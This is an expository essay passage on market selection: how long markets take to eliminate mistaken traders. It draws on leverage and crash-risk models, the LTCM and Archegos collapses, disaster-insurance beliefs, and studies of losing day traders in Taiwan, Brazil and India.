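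Four years is too short if investors are choosing among many funds, because some worthless strategies will have excellent records by luck. Farmer calls this the "millionth monkey" problem. Among 20 independent strategies with no skill, the chance that at least one is two standard deviations ahead is 37 per cent, and among 100 it is 90 per cent. To expect only one false success among 1,000 strategies, investors would have to require a lead of about 3.1 standard deviations, which lengthens the wait from four years to nearly ten.

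The strategy also needs enough capital to affect prices. A fund that earns 25 per cent a year and reinvests everything takes about ten years to grow tenfold, and about 30 years to turn a million dollars into a billion. If new investors help it double every year, it reaches a billion in ten years.

Farmer and Geanakoplos (2008), in *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics*, describe a further delay. If a change in the market, such as the first sale of bonds backed by pooled mortgages, creates a new opportunity with a Sharpe ratio of 1, a trader needs about four years of data to find it. Convincing investors takes another four years of real trading, so at least eight years pass before much capital arrives. That capital then shrinks the opportunity, which makes it harder for others to detect.

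They illustrate this with two signals that Prediction Company used to forecast stock prices two weeks ahead. The first signal's correlation with later price movements fell from about 14 per cent in 1975 to about 4 per cent in 1998, when it was still profitable. At a steady rate of decline, the correlation would have halved about every 13 years. The second signal became available in 1983, after a change in reporting rules, and grew stronger for more than a decade. The firm developed both signals on data from 1991 to 1998, so they are not a random sample of market patterns. The firm would not have found a pattern that traders had eliminated by 1985.

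Farmer's estimate of years to decades is compatible with the centuries in the simulation, because the detection formula gives both timescales, depending on the size of a strategy's advantage. If new capital cuts the advantage from 1 to 0.5, the time needed to detect it rises from four years to 16. At an advantage of 0.1, detection takes centuries.

Cherkashin and colleagues measure inefficiency in their betting game by how fast a perfectly informed player with hardly any money could grow rich. In a simulation with 3,000 fixed strategies and a fair coin, inefficiency falls in proportion to one over the number of rounds, so it halves between rounds 1,000 and 2,000 and again by round 4,000. Each round removes a smaller share of the remaining inefficiency because most of the wealth already belongs to players who are nearly right, and their growth rates hardly differ.

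The market converges even more slowly if betting on an outcome makes it more likely, as when investors' confidence in a company brings it the money it needs to succeed. At one intermediate strength of this feedback, inefficiency falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds, the same rate at which traders with one extra parameter to learn lose relative wealth. With stronger feedback, inefficiency almost stops falling.

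### Fixed strategies and real traders

A market with three unchanging strategies leaves out much of what real traders do. In *How market ecology, leverage and network dynamics explain market malfunction*, a response to a talk by Farmer at the Bank of Canada, MacGee (2021) objects that people look ahead in a way that animals in an ecosystem do not. If the strategies' wealth predicts mispricing, someone should invent a strategy to profit from it. MacGee asks what would stop them, and suggests that the strategy might cost more to develop than it would earn.

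Part of the answer is that, by the detection formula, a newcomer may need decades to show that a modest advantage is real. Scholl and colleagues also added a more sophisticated trader to their market, one that estimated the growth-optimal portfolio from public data. It usually survived for a long time, but it could go bankrupt if prices rose for years and then fell suddenly, because the long rise led it to borrow too much. It also made the market less stable. This trader learned only from past prices and dividends, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a trader understood the whole market.

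*The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) describes a model by Lux and Marchesi in which investors switch between value investing and trend following, depending on which is more profitable. Switching can change the mix of strategies much faster than gains and losses can, but investors who switch because of recent results rely on the same noisy evidence as fund investors. In *FinEvo* (2026), a simulation of evolving strategies, the pattern of dominance changed within a single trading day. Few strategies were dominant together in the morning, but a small, stable group of dominant strategies had formed by the close. A change over a few hours is not evidence that the better strategies have won.

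Some real investors seem to keep their strategies for years. *Clusters of investors around Initial Public Offering* (2019) found groups of investors who traded in similar ways, and similar groups formed repeatedly across several years and stocks. One group of institutions was especially persistent. This makes fixed strategies a more reasonable approximation but does not show which groups gained wealth.

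The results also depend on the simulation's rules. Vie and colleagues built a successor, Evology, which has the same three types of strategy but handles demand and bankruptcy differently. After 150 years, noise traders held only 5 to 20 per cent of the wealth in runs from most starting points, and value investors held about 70 per cent. The 43 per cent share for noise traders in the earlier model is therefore not a forecast for real markets.

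*Towards Evology* (Vié and Farmer, 2023) extended the model to 21 stocks with real company accounts and added index funds and households. The simulated prices did not yet match historical ones, and they depended heavily on the random behaviour assigned to households. The sizes of the investor groups still needed calibration, so the model could not be used to test how fast wealth had moved between them.

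*Revisiting the excess volatility puzzle through the lens of the Chiarella model* (Kurth, Majewski and Bouchaud, 2026) fits a model with value investors, trend followers and noise traders to monthly prices of stock indices, bonds, commodities and currencies, some going back to about 1800. For stock indices, noise traders added about four times as much volatility as changes in fundamental value did. Mispricing typically faded over two to five years.

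Prices can therefore return towards value within a few years even if selection takes centuries, because value investors can correct a price without first taking the noise traders' wealth. But Kurth and colleagues do not track traders' wealth, and they assume that each type of trader's influence stays constant throughout the period. They also infer fundamental value from the prices themselves. Their results fit a market in which the three strategies coexist, but cannot show whether one was slowly displacing another.

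Measuring that directly would require records of who traded with whom, which are hard to get. Farmer (2021), in the talk MacGee responded to, pointed out that regulators already have the data. Baron and colleagues used Swedish records of this kind, but five years of data can reveal only differences in Sharpe ratio of about 0.9 or more at two standard deviations. Most investors probably differ by less than that, and detecting those smaller differences would take several generations of data, even with complete records.

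## Overleveraged traders between rare crashes

A trader can forecast returns perfectly and still fall behind by borrowing too much. Someone who owns 100 dollars, borrows 200 and puts it all into stocks has a leverage of 3, because the position is three times their own wealth. In ordinary years, too much leverage gradually slows the growth of wealth, much as a mistaken belief does. An overleveraged trader may still get richer than cautious ones until a crash, when they can lose everything within days.

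### What excess leverage costs in ordinary years

In the growth formula from the first section, a stock position worth f times a trader's wealth adds f·m − ½·f²·s² to the safe rate, with m for the stock's average return above that rate and s for its volatility. Call the best leverage, m/s², f*, so that m = f*·s². Growth above the safe rate is then ½·f*²·s² at the best leverage and f·f*·s² − ½·f²·s² at any other. Subtracting the second from the first gives

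shortfall in growth = ½·s²·(f − f*)²

The penalty is half the variance of the stock's return, multiplied by the squared difference between the trader's leverage and the best leverage. Li (2022), in *Three Essays in Macroeconomics and Finance*, derives the same penalty for a trader who holds the wrong amount of stock because of a mistaken belief.

Suppose the stock returns 5 per cent a year more than the safe rate, with a volatility of 16 per cent. The best leverage is then 0.05/0.0256, or about 1.95. The table shows how long a trader's wealth takes to halve relative to that of a trader with this leverage.

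| Leverage | Average return above the safe rate | Growth of log wealth above the safe rate | Shortfall | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 60 years |
| 1.95 | 9.8% | 4.9% | 0 | – |
| 3 | 15% | 3.5% | 1.4% | 49 years |
| 4 | 20% | −0.5% | 5.4% | 13 years |
| 5 | 25% | −7.0% | 11.9% | 6 years |

At a leverage of about 3.9, twice the best level, log wealth grows only at the safe rate, so the typical trader earns nothing extra for the risk. Above that level, they would do better to own no stock.

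The average return keeps rising with leverage, which hides how poor the typical result becomes. After 20 years at leverage 4, a trader's wealth would average about 55 times what the safe asset would have given them, but the median would be 9 per cent less than the safe asset pays. Someone who cares only about average wealth, or who gambles with other people's money, might still choose leverage 4 knowing the odds. A trader at leverage 3 loses as much growth as one who overestimates the stock's return by 2.7 percentage points, but better forecasts would not help the overleveraged trader.

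It is also hard to tell from a trader's results that leverage of 3 is a mistake. The trader's wealth grows almost as fast as that of someone who never borrows, and the shortfall against a trader using the best leverage takes about 140 years to exceed one standard deviation of luck. If lenders charge one percentage point more than the safe rate, the best leverage falls to about 1.6. A trader at leverage 3 then falls behind faster, by 2.6 per cent a year, and their wealth relative to that of a trader using the best leverage halves every 26 years.

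### When prices fall too fast to sell

The formula assumes that the trader constantly adjusts the position to keep leverage fixed. A trader with 100 dollars who borrows 200 to buy 300 dollars of stock has a leverage of 3. If prices fall by 10 per cent, the trader's wealth falls to 70 dollars while the debt stays the same, so leverage rises to nearly 4, and the trader has to sell stock to bring it back to 3. A trader who kept doing this while prices gradually fell by a third would keep about 30 per cent of their wealth. If prices fell by a third before the trader could sell anything, the stock would be worth only the 200 dollars owed, and the trader would have nothing left.

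The ruin hazard is the yearly probability of a loss that ends a trader or firm. If the hazard stays at h, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht), and the median time to ruin is 0.693/h. Suppose a sudden fall of one third, enough to ruin a trader at leverage 3, happens once in 50 years on average. The hazard is then 0.02, and the median time to ruin is about 35 years. About 90 per cent of such traders survive five years, 82 per cent survive ten, and 14 per cent survive a century. A trader who has lasted 30 years is no safer than a new one, because the chance of a crash next year is still 2 per cent. The same formula applies to any firm that a single failure can end, including one that relies on AI.

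More leverage raises the hazard of ruin, because smaller falls are enough to cause it and they happen more often. A sudden fall of 25 per cent would ruin a trader at leverage 4, and a fall of 10 per cent would ruin one at leverage 10.

In the years before a crash, wealth can shift toward overleveraged traders. Suppose the 5 per cent return and 16 per cent volatility are long-run figures that include the crashes. Calm years must then have a higher return, about 5.7 per cent above the safe rate, and a lower volatility, a little over 15 per cent. In those years, the log wealth of a trader at leverage 3 grows by about 6.5 per cent a year above the safe rate, while that of a trader who never borrows grows by 4.5 per cent. The leveraged trader's wealth relative to the other's doubles in about 35 years, which is also the median time to ruin.

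To find long-run growth, add the crashes back in:

growth = safe rate + f·m − ½·f²·s² + h·ln(1 − f·x)

Here m and s are the figures for calm years, h is the yearly chance of a crash and x is the size of the fall. Allowing for crashes lowers the best leverage only slightly, from 1.95 to about 1.74. Even at leverage 2, where a crash destroys two thirds of the trader's wealth, long-run growth is close to its maximum. But at 2.9 it is slightly below the safe rate, and at 3 it is minus infinity, because a single crash wipes the trader out. Under the smooth formula, growth at leverage 3 was only 1.4 percentage points a year lower than at the best leverage.

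In calm years, leverage of 3 slightly outperforms even the best long-run leverage. Investors who ranked these traders by their records would tend to put the trader with leverage of 3 first until the crash that ruins that trader.

### Optimists who sell disaster insurance

Traders can also expose themselves to a crash by selling insurance against it. In *Rare Disasters and Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, Chen, Joslin and Tran (2010) model an economy in which investors disagree about how often disasters happen. A disaster cuts total consumption by 40 per cent. Pessimists put the yearly chance at 1.7 per cent (about once in 60 years) and optimists at 0.1 per cent (once in 1,000 years). They agree about everything else, and all have a risk aversion of 4.

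If pessimists owned nearly everything, they would pay about 13 cents a year for insurance that pays a dollar in a disaster. Optimists think this price is far too high, so they sell insurance worth up to 40 per cent of their wealth. They collect the premiums in the meantime, but risk losing 70 per cent of their consumption if a disaster comes.

The table shows what happens to the optimists' share of wealth over 50 years. The probabilities assume that the pessimists are right.

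| Disasters in 50 years | Probability | Optimists' final wealth share, starting from 10% | Optimists' final wealth share, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.7% | 12.2% | 55.7% |
| 1 | 36.3% | 6.0% | 35.5% |
| 2 | 15.4% | 2.9% | 19.3% |
| 3 | 4.4% | 1.4% | 9.6% |

The most likely single outcome is that the mistaken group, the optimists, gets richer. It still vanishes in the long run, because a disaster costs it far more than a calm year brings in. The condition on marginal utilities from the calibrated economies implies that each calm year raises the optimists' relative consumption by about 0.4 per cent, while each disaster roughly halves it, wiping out the gains from about 177 calm years.

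Chen and colleagues contrast this slow process with what happens to investors who are wrong about ordinary growth. In an economy that grows by 2.5 per cent a year, a group that expects no growth and starts with 99 per cent of the wealth has a 92.4 per cent chance of holding less than 1 per cent after 50 years. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because expecting no growth is a much bigger mistake than the optimists' mistake about disasters. Measured by relative entropy, the optimists' mistake is only as bad as misjudging growth by half a percentage point, and over the very long run these two mistakes would cost investors the same.

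A mistake about disasters differs from other mistakes because almost all the losses come when a disaster strikes. Li's formula for two traders' relative wealth, applied to the same beliefs with logarithmic utility, implies that the optimist gains 1.6 per cent a year relative to the accurate trader until a disaster, which cuts the optimist's relative wealth to one seventeenth of its previous level. The average rate of loss implies a halving time of about 22 years, but that is a poor guide to a typical history. In half of all histories there is no disaster in the first 41 years, and by then the optimist's relative wealth has nearly doubled.

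Experience does little to correct the optimists. Chen and colleagues point out that a century without a disaster is weak evidence even against a yearly chance of 3 per cent, since at that rate about 5 per cent of centuries would have no disaster. Li calculates that a statistician with a hundred years of data, choosing between crash frequencies of 12 and 20 per cent a year during bad times, would pick the wrong one about 15 per cent of the time.

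As optimists gain wealth, prices reflect less of the risk of disaster. If pessimists own everything, stocks return 4.7 per cent a year more than the safe asset. When optimists hold 10 per cent of the wealth, this premium is 2.7 per cent, and after 120 years without a disaster it falls to 2.0. The next disaster ruins many of the people who were selling insurance, so the premium jumps just when everyone else wants protection. In the published version, Chen, Joslin and Tran (2012) call disaster risk "latent" because a small number of optimists can keep so much of it from showing in prices.

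In Li's main model of market selection, traders have logarithmic utility and can hold only a stock and a safe bond. Traders who are too optimistic about crashes hold more of the stock, so they earn more between crashes and lose more in them. The opposite is true of traders who fear crashes too much. Both kinds vanish if an accurate trader is present, even though nobody can buy disaster insurance. In Blume and Easley's examples of incomplete markets, by contrast, mistaken traders can survive by saving more, which Li's model rules out because all traders save the same fraction of their wealth.

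A separate simulation in the thesis follows an economy with three crashes in a century. The fearful group slowly loses relative wealth in normal times and recovers sharply in each crash. Anyone who measured the trend only between two crashes would conclude that the fearful group was the one making a mistake.

The optimists in these models can always pay what they owe. Chen and colleagues note that real sellers of disaster insurance would probably have to post collateral, assets that a lender can seize if the sellers fail to pay. Demands for more collateral can end a leveraged trader's career before the bet is over, and they played a large part in two well-documented collapses.

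### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy people and institutions. It began trading in 1994 with a lot of capital, and its partners included several famous financial economists. The official account is *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two main market regulators.

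LTCM earned about 40 per cent after fees in both 1995 and 1996, and just under 20 per cent in 1997, so an investor's money more than doubled in three years. At the end of 1997, the fund returned 2.7 billion dollars to its investors, which reduced its capital to 4.8 billion. It apparently kept its positions as large as before, which alone raised its leverage by more than half.

By the end of August 1998, LTCM had over $125 billion of assets, more than 25 times its capital at the start of the year and about 54 times the $2.3 billion of capital it had left. These ratios are not comparable with the same leverage in stocks, because the fund mostly held government bonds and offset many purchases by selling similar securities. LTCM maintained that its overall risk was about the same as that of an unleveraged investment in large US stocks.

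Much of the portfolio was a single bet that markets would become calmer. The fund bought riskier or harder-to-sell assets and sold safer ones, expecting the gap between their prices to narrow. Like the optimists who sell disaster insurance, it did well in calm periods and was vulnerable in a general panic.

On 17 August 1998, Russia devalued the ruble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world panicked and rushed into safe assets, and the price gaps widened almost everywhere at once. LTCM lost 1.8 billion dollars that month, or 44 per cent of the capital it had at the end of July. If its risk had matched that of a stock index with a volatility of 16 per cent, the loss would have been more than nine standard deviations. The positions were too big to sell quickly, and lenders demanded more collateral as prices moved against them.

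On 23 September, 37 days after the Russian announcement, fourteen banks and securities firms agreed to take over the fund. They put in about 3.6 billion dollars for 90 per cent of it. The original owners kept the other 10 per cent, worth about 400 million dollars at that price, compared with capital of 4.8 billion in January.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the negotiations, but the firms supplied the money because they expected to lose more if the fund defaulted. LTCM estimated that its 17 largest trading partners would lose 3 to 5 billion dollars in total. The rescue prevented a forced sale of the whole portfolio, and the fund was still operating when the Working Group reported the following April.

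### Archegos

Archegos Capital Management was the family office of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager, so it invested family wealth rather than outside clients' money. Credit Suisse was one of several banks that financed Hwang's positions. The account here relies mainly on the bank's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a law firm prepared for a committee of the bank's directors.

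Archegos had about 500 million dollars in 2012 and 3.9 billion in 2016. In early 2020 its wealth fell from 3.5 billion to 2 billion in about two months, but by mid-December it had risen almost fivefold, to 9.8 billion. An observer in December would have seen a trader who had survived a severe market fall and come back much richer.

Much of the leverage came from swaps, contracts in which the bank pays the client when a stock rises and the client pays the bank when it falls. The client gets the stock's gains and losses without buying it, and posts a deposit, called margin, to protect the bank. Until 2019, Archegos posted margins of 15 to 25 per cent on its swaps with Credit Suisse. The bank then cut the standard rate to 7.5 per cent, which let Archegos take a position of 13 dollars for each dollar of deposit, up from about five.

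Credit Suisse fixed the dollar amount of each Archegos deposit when the swap began. As the stocks rose, the deposits shrank as a percentage of the positions, averaging 5.9 per cent by September 2020. The bank also paid Archegos its gains in cash, including about 1.1 billion dollars in the last three months of 2020, so it did not hold those gains as protection against later losses.

Credit Suisse's own controls detected the danger. By August 2020, the bank estimated that it could lose about 530 million dollars if Archegos defaulted, against a limit of 20 million. Staff switched to a less severe test of the portfolio, and Archegos failed that too. In early 2021, the bank raised the limits. It then asked Archegos to accept margins that would rise with risk, but Archegos ignored the request. Between 11 and 19 March, while waiting for an answer, Credit Suisse paid Archegos another 2.4 billion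 dollars.

On Monday 22 March, Archegos's largest holding, the media company ViacomCBS, fell by 6.7 per cent. Two days later, another large holding, Tencent Music, fell by 20 per cent. On Thursday, Archegos told its banks that it had 120 billion dollars of positions, including bets on falling prices, and 9 to 10 billion of its own money left, a ratio of about 12 or 13 to 1. It asked the banks to wait while it sold gradually, but they refused. On Friday morning, Credit Suisse declared Archegos in default and began to sell.

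Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, which according to Bloomberg was far more than its Wall Street counterparts lost. The bank dismissed nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay from staff, a little over one cent for each dollar lost.

### Lenders who relax in good years

In both cases, the lenders could have limited leverage long before the crash, but competition pushed them to ease their terms. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets found that banks had loosened their collateral terms before 1998 to win business from hedge funds. When Archegos asked for lower margins, it pointed out that another bank offered them. Good results made lenders more willing to grant such requests, so the traders who most needed limits often avoided them.

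Each lender also saw only part of the borrower's portfolio. LTCM had about 75 counterparties in short-term secured loans and about 50 in privately negotiated derivatives. An analyst at Credit Suisse worried that Archegos held the same stocks through other banks, and that one bank's margin call could set off sales that hurt them all. Prices crashed when several banks had to sell together, though one bank could have managed the sale alone.

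Leverage made both firms fragile, but it did not determine when they failed. If Russia had not defaulted in 1998, LTCM might have earned good returns for several more years with the same portfolio. Archegos was heavily exposed by the end of 2020 but did not collapse until March 2021. A highly leveraged fund's survival through a calm decade is therefore weak evidence that its strategy is sound.

### Who pays and who stays in business

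A borrower with limited liability cannot lose more than their own stake. In the example with 100 dollars of wealth and 200 of debt, a sudden fall of 40 per cent leaves the trader with stock worth 180 dollars. The trader loses 100 dollars and the lender loses 20. The lender therefore bears part of the loss from the trader's mistake, despite not having chosen the leverage and even if the lender's own beliefs about stocks were accurate.

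Fund managers can keep the fees they earn on gains that their investors later lose. A typical hedge fund manager in the 1990s took 20 per cent of each year's profits. Suppose a fund starts with 100 million dollars, earns 20 per cent a year before fees for five years and then loses everything. The manager has collected about 27.5 million dollars, while an investor who stayed to the end has nothing. Managers who invest heavily in their own funds have more reason to be careful, but this did not save LTCM, whose partners lost very large sums, or Hwang, who was risking mostly his own wealth.

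Investors who withdraw before a crash also keep their gains. LTCM paid out 2.7 billion dollars at the end of 1997, so that money was not exposed to the fund's losses nine months later. Some of the money that leveraged funds attract in good years therefore survives the crash, and its owners can invest it in the next fund with a similar strategy.

Hedge funds close much more often than crashes happen. The Working Group followed 397 funds from the end of 1994, and by the end of 1998 only 57.7 per cent were still operating. Among funds that bet on broad economic trends, the figure was 35.1 per cent. These figures imply annual closure rates of about 13 per cent for all the funds and 23 per cent for the second group. Most funds had little leverage, and those that failed usually closed before they had lost everything, so these rates don't measure how fast wealth disappears.

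The people who run a failed firm can start another. Hwang's earlier hedge fund, Tiger Asia, pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012, returned its outside investors' money, and then became Archegos. Credit Suisse kept it as a client throughout and did not begin its first formal review of the risk to the bank's reputation until 2015.

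## Day traders who lose, leave and are replaced

Most people who lose money trading do so in small accounts, and they quit without the news coverage and investigations that follow a hedge fund's collapse. Exchanges, brokers and regulators keep records of these accounts, which researchers have used to follow small traders in Taiwan, Brazil and India. In Taiwan, most day traders lost money and most quit within a year, yet day traders' share of all trading stayed about the same for more than a decade.

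### Who made money in Taiwan

*The cross-section of speculator skill* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2014) uses a record of every trade on the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1992 to 2006, with a code for each trader. It defines day trading as buying and selling the same stock on the same day, which few people do except to speculate. About 450,000 people day traded in an average year, and their day trades made up 17 per cent of all trading.

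About 277,000 people day traded more than roughly 20,000 US dollars' worth of stock in the year. About 20 per cent of this group beat the market after commissions and taxes, but many were just lucky. To find the skilled ones, Barber and colleagues ranked traders by their returns in one year and checked how they did in the next. Only the top 4,000, less than 1 per cent of all day traders, reliably made money again. The best 500 earned 0.38 per cent a day after costs, while traders with a losing record lost 0.29 per cent a day.

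Barber, Lee and colleagues (2018) found in *Learning Fast or Slow* that day traders as a group lost money after costs in every one of the 15 years studied. Their loss was 0.07 per cent a day before costs and 0.24 per cent after them, so about 70 per cent of it went to brokers and to the government, which charged a tax of 0.3 per cent on each sale. Such costs can empty a trader's account without any of the money going to other traders.

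### Three speeds

The speed at which markets eliminate bad traders can mean how fast an account shrinks, how fast a person stops trading, or how fast bad traders' share of all trading falls. These three rates are very different in Taiwan.

A trader who put a whole account into average day trades once a day would lose half of it, relative to the market, in about 290 trading days. The busiest traders with a losing record lost 0.35 per cent a day, which would halve an account in about 200 days. An investor who overestimates a stock's return by 3 percentage points takes 35 years to fall that far behind. Actual accounts shrink more slowly if their owners trade only occasionally, and faster if they borrow to trade.

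Day traders also quit quickly. Barber and colleagues followed everyone who had day traded on at least ten days, and counted them as having quit once they went 12 months without a day trade. After one year, 44 per cent were still day trading, after two years 24 per cent, and after three years 15 per cent. Among those still trading at the start of each year, the share who quit fell from 56 per cent in the first year to 38 per cent in the third.

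Day trading stayed at about 20 per cent of the exchange's volume from 1995 to 2006, and the number of day traders showed no clear trend from 1997 onwards. In *Learning, Fast or Slow*, the published version of the 2018 paper, Barber, Lee and colleagues (2020) find that people with a history of losses did 74 per cent of day trading, and estimate that 97 per cent of day traders were likely to lose money in future.

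### How a losing group keeps its place

Suppose 1,000 losing traders start the year with 10,000 dollars each, and by December each has lost half of it. Half of the traders then quit and withdraw their remaining 5,000 dollars each. The other 500 top up their accounts to 10,000 dollars from their wages, and 500 newcomers arrive with 10,000 dollars each. The next year again starts with 1,000 losing traders and 10 million dollars between them.

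After ten years, only about one of the original 1,000 day traders is still trading, and the average career lasts two years. But because new traders replace those who leave, the group still loses 5 million dollars a year, and its share of trading never falls if everyone else trades as much as before.

The table shows how much of the original 10 million dollars the group would have after five years with and without newcomers and top-ups.

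| | Remaining traders add no money | Remaining traders top up their accounts |
|---|---|---|
| No newcomers | 0.1% | 3% |
| 500 newcomers a year | 67% | 100% |

Newcomers do more to sustain the group than account refills do. Without newcomers, traders who refill their accounts every year only delay the group's disappearance, because half of them leave each year.

The 5 million dollars lost each year goes to better traders, brokers and the tax office. The better traders probably take much of their gains out of the market, because firms that profit from small traders, like the high-frequency firms described earlier, can only use so much capital. If they left all their gains in, they would hold a growing share of the money in the market.

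Barber and colleagues found that more people in Taiwan started day trading after the stock market had risen, and after a week in which existing day traders had done well. The effect of other traders' success faded quickly, which the researchers say is consistent with people bragging about their latest wins. So even though day traders lose money as a group, a good week can attract newcomers to replace those who quit.

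The models in earlier sections leave out wages, so a trader who loses money in them has less to trade with from then on. A real trading account may be only a small part of its owner's wealth. Someone with a salary and 400,000 dollars in property and savings who loses 5,000 dollars a year is losing 1.25 per cent of their wealth, and can replace it from the next few pay cheques. In Taiwan, people who had day traded on 400 days or more were still day trading, although only 9 per cent of them had made money overall. An account that lost 0.35 per cent a day would shrink to a quarter of its original size after 400 days. Many of these traders must therefore have added money or risked only part of what they had.

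### Brazilians who kept going for 300 days

*Day Trading for a Living?* (Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti, 2020) tested whether people who last a long time do fairly well, as they should if bad traders quit and good ones stay. It covered everyone who began day trading Brazilian stock index futures between 2013 and 2015. A future is a contract to buy or sell at a set price on a later date, and it lets people take large positions with little money. Of these traders, 1,551 persisted for more than 300 days, according to BloombergQuint's *Day Traders in Brazil Study Would’ve Done Better With 9-to-5 Job*. In that group, 97 per cent lost money, only 1.1 per cent earned more than the minimum wage, and 0.5 per cent earned more than a bank teller's starting salary.

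A version from four months earlier, *Day trading for a living?* (2020), found no evidence that the traders learned by trading. The top earner made an average of 310 US dollars a day, with a standard deviation of 2,560 dollars. After 300 days, that average is only about two standard errors above zero. Among 1,551 traders with no skill and no costs, about 28 would have done as well by luck.

The 97 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 80 per cent who failed to beat the market in a typical year in Taiwan, because a trader who loses on average is more likely to be behind the longer they trade. Suppose a trader has a 54 per cent chance of losing on any one day, and their daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution. Their chance of being behind is about 71 per cent after 30 trading days and 96 per cent after 300. More than a quarter of such traders would still be ahead after 30 days,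 and could easily think they were skilled.

The COVID-19 pandemic brought in many newcomers. Chague and Giovannetti (2025) report in *As pandemias de COVID-19 e de day trade no Brasil* that the number of Brazilians day trading futures on a given day roughly doubled within months, to about 100,000. It stayed near that level through 2021 and then declined gradually, but remained higher than before the pandemic. Between March 2020 and the end of 2023, 968,512 people day traded futures. They lost 9.9 billion reais before costs, an average of about 10,200 each, and as a group they lost money on 96 per cent of days.

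No occupation in Chague and Giovannetti's study made money on average. The average loss was 34,900 reais for doctors, 12,500 for engineers, 3,600 for students and 2,700 for building porters. Many of these people had jobs that could pay for another attempt, although the study does not record how much money they added to their accounts.

### India, where millions left in a year

India has one of the world's largest markets in equity derivatives, which are futures and options on stocks and stock indices. Most small traders there use index options, which pay out if an index is above or below a set level on a certain date. The latest figures come from *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* by Patankar and Rath (2026), economists at the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI). They counted the traders in the whole market and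 calculated profits after costs for about 90 per cent of them.

In the table, the share of traders who lost money in 2024 comes from Business Today's *Proprietary traders derivatives profits fall in FY26 says Sebi study* (2026), and the total loss for that year comes from The Week's *91pc of individual traders lose money in equity derivatives in FY25* (2025). Each year ends in March.

| Year | Individual traders | First-time traders | Previous year's traders who stopped | Share who lost money | Total net loss, rupees |
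|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9.6 million | 4.3 million | 1.5 million (22%) | 91.1% | 0.75 trillion |
| 2025 | 10.6 million | 3.4 million | 2.6 million (27%) | 90.9% | 1.12 trillion |
| 2026 | 8.8 million | 2.1 million | 4.6 million (43%) | 87.7% | 0.92 trillion |

The rise in losses from 2024 to 2025 is somewhat overstated, because SEBI later added two brokers to its sample, which raised the 2025 figure above the original 1.06 trillion rupees. Total losses fell in 2026 only because there were fewer traders. The average loss per trader rose slightly, from 113,000 rupees in 2025 to 117,000 in 2026.

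About 57 per cent of the people who traded in 2025 traded again in 2026. Open Magazine's *SEBI F&O Loss Study Explained* reports that about 90 per cent of those who kept trading after losing money two years in a row lost again. That is barely higher than the rate for all traders, so two losing years are a weak predictor of which traders will do worse than the rest.

The number of individual traders fell by 18 per cent in 2026 because newcomers did not replace everyone who left. Even so, individuals made up 38 per cent of trading in index options in early 2026, down from a peak of 40 per cent in late 2025 but up from 33 per cent in the spring of 2021. Their share held up because most of those who left had traded very little. In the broker sample, the number of traders fell by 20 per cent but their total trading fell by only 5 per cent. Individuals lost ground in other derivatives, and their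 share of trading in single-stock futures fell from 21 to 13 per cent over the same five years.

The Indian records also suggest that much of the lost money came from outside the market. Of the 12.3 million people in the sample who traded in 2025 or 2026, 78 per cent had less than 100,000 rupees in shares and stock funds at the end of the period. Patankar and Rath attribute 70 per cent of all losses to this group, which averages about 150,000 rupees per person over two years. These traders must have covered their losses from wages, savings, loans or shares they had since sold.

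About three quarters of traders with income records declared less than 500,000 rupees a year, and this group bore 53 per cent of the losses in 2026. If those records are representative, these traders lost an average of about 82,000 rupees, or at least a sixth of a year's income. People with such losses cannot keep refilling their accounts for long, so the trading population depends more on newcomers.

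### Do people quit because they have learned?

A trader who stops after losing money may have realised that they are bad at trading, or may just have run out of money. Someone who has only run out of money may come back after payday.

In Taiwan, day traders with heavy losses were more likely to quit. Those who had lost a little under 0.3 per cent a day quit at a rate 6 per cent higher than traders who were barely profitable. At a loss of almost 0.6 per cent a day, the rate was 36 per cent higher, and at almost 0.9 per cent it was 72 per cent higher. Barber and colleagues take this as strong evidence that traders learn about their own ability. But traders running out of money would produce much the same pattern, and the exchange's trading records don't include bank balances.

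Running out of money probably does not explain most of the early exits. After 49 days, a beginner who loses 0.3 per cent a day has lost at most about 15 per cent of the money they trade with, unless they borrowed to trade. Learning doesn't explain most of the exits either, because profitable traders left almost as often. Among traders with 10 to 49 days of experience, 11.7 per cent of those with losses quit in a given month, compared with 11.4 per cent of those with profits. Many people seem to try day trading for a while and then lose interest.

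The difference was larger among people with at least 50 days of experience, but still small. About 4.7 per cent of those with losses quit each month, against 3.6 per cent of those with profits. For people who trade every month, this comes to about 44 and 36 per cent a year. If nobody new arrived and nobody moved between the two groups, the ratio of losing to profitable traders would take about five years to halve. So most losing traders leave quickly, but this does little to improve the mix of those who remain.

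Some economists argue that it is rational to trade at a loss for a while to find out whether one has talent. Barber and colleagues test this using day traders' total profits. Suppose 100 people try day trading each year. Ninety-five of them lose 1 dollar each and quit, while the other five stay for ten years and make 3 dollars a year each. Over their careers, the 100 make 55 dollars in total. From the tenth year on, the market contains 50 skilled traders and 95 losing beginners, who together also make 55 dollars each year. So if newcomers can expect to profit over a career, day traders as a group should profit each year. In Taiwan the group lost money every year, so newcomers who traded to make money would, on average, have done better not to start.

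Barber and colleagues think that many day traders are overconfident, and that some credit their wins to skill and blame their losses on bad luck. These traders learn from losses, but too slowly. Others may trade for fun. When Taiwan introduced a national lottery, trading on its stock exchange fell by about a quarter, which suggests that many people had been trading to gamble. Barber and colleagues cannot tell how much trading each motive explains. Someone who knows the odds and enjoys trading has no mistaken belief to correct, and will stop only when it gets too expensive or boring.

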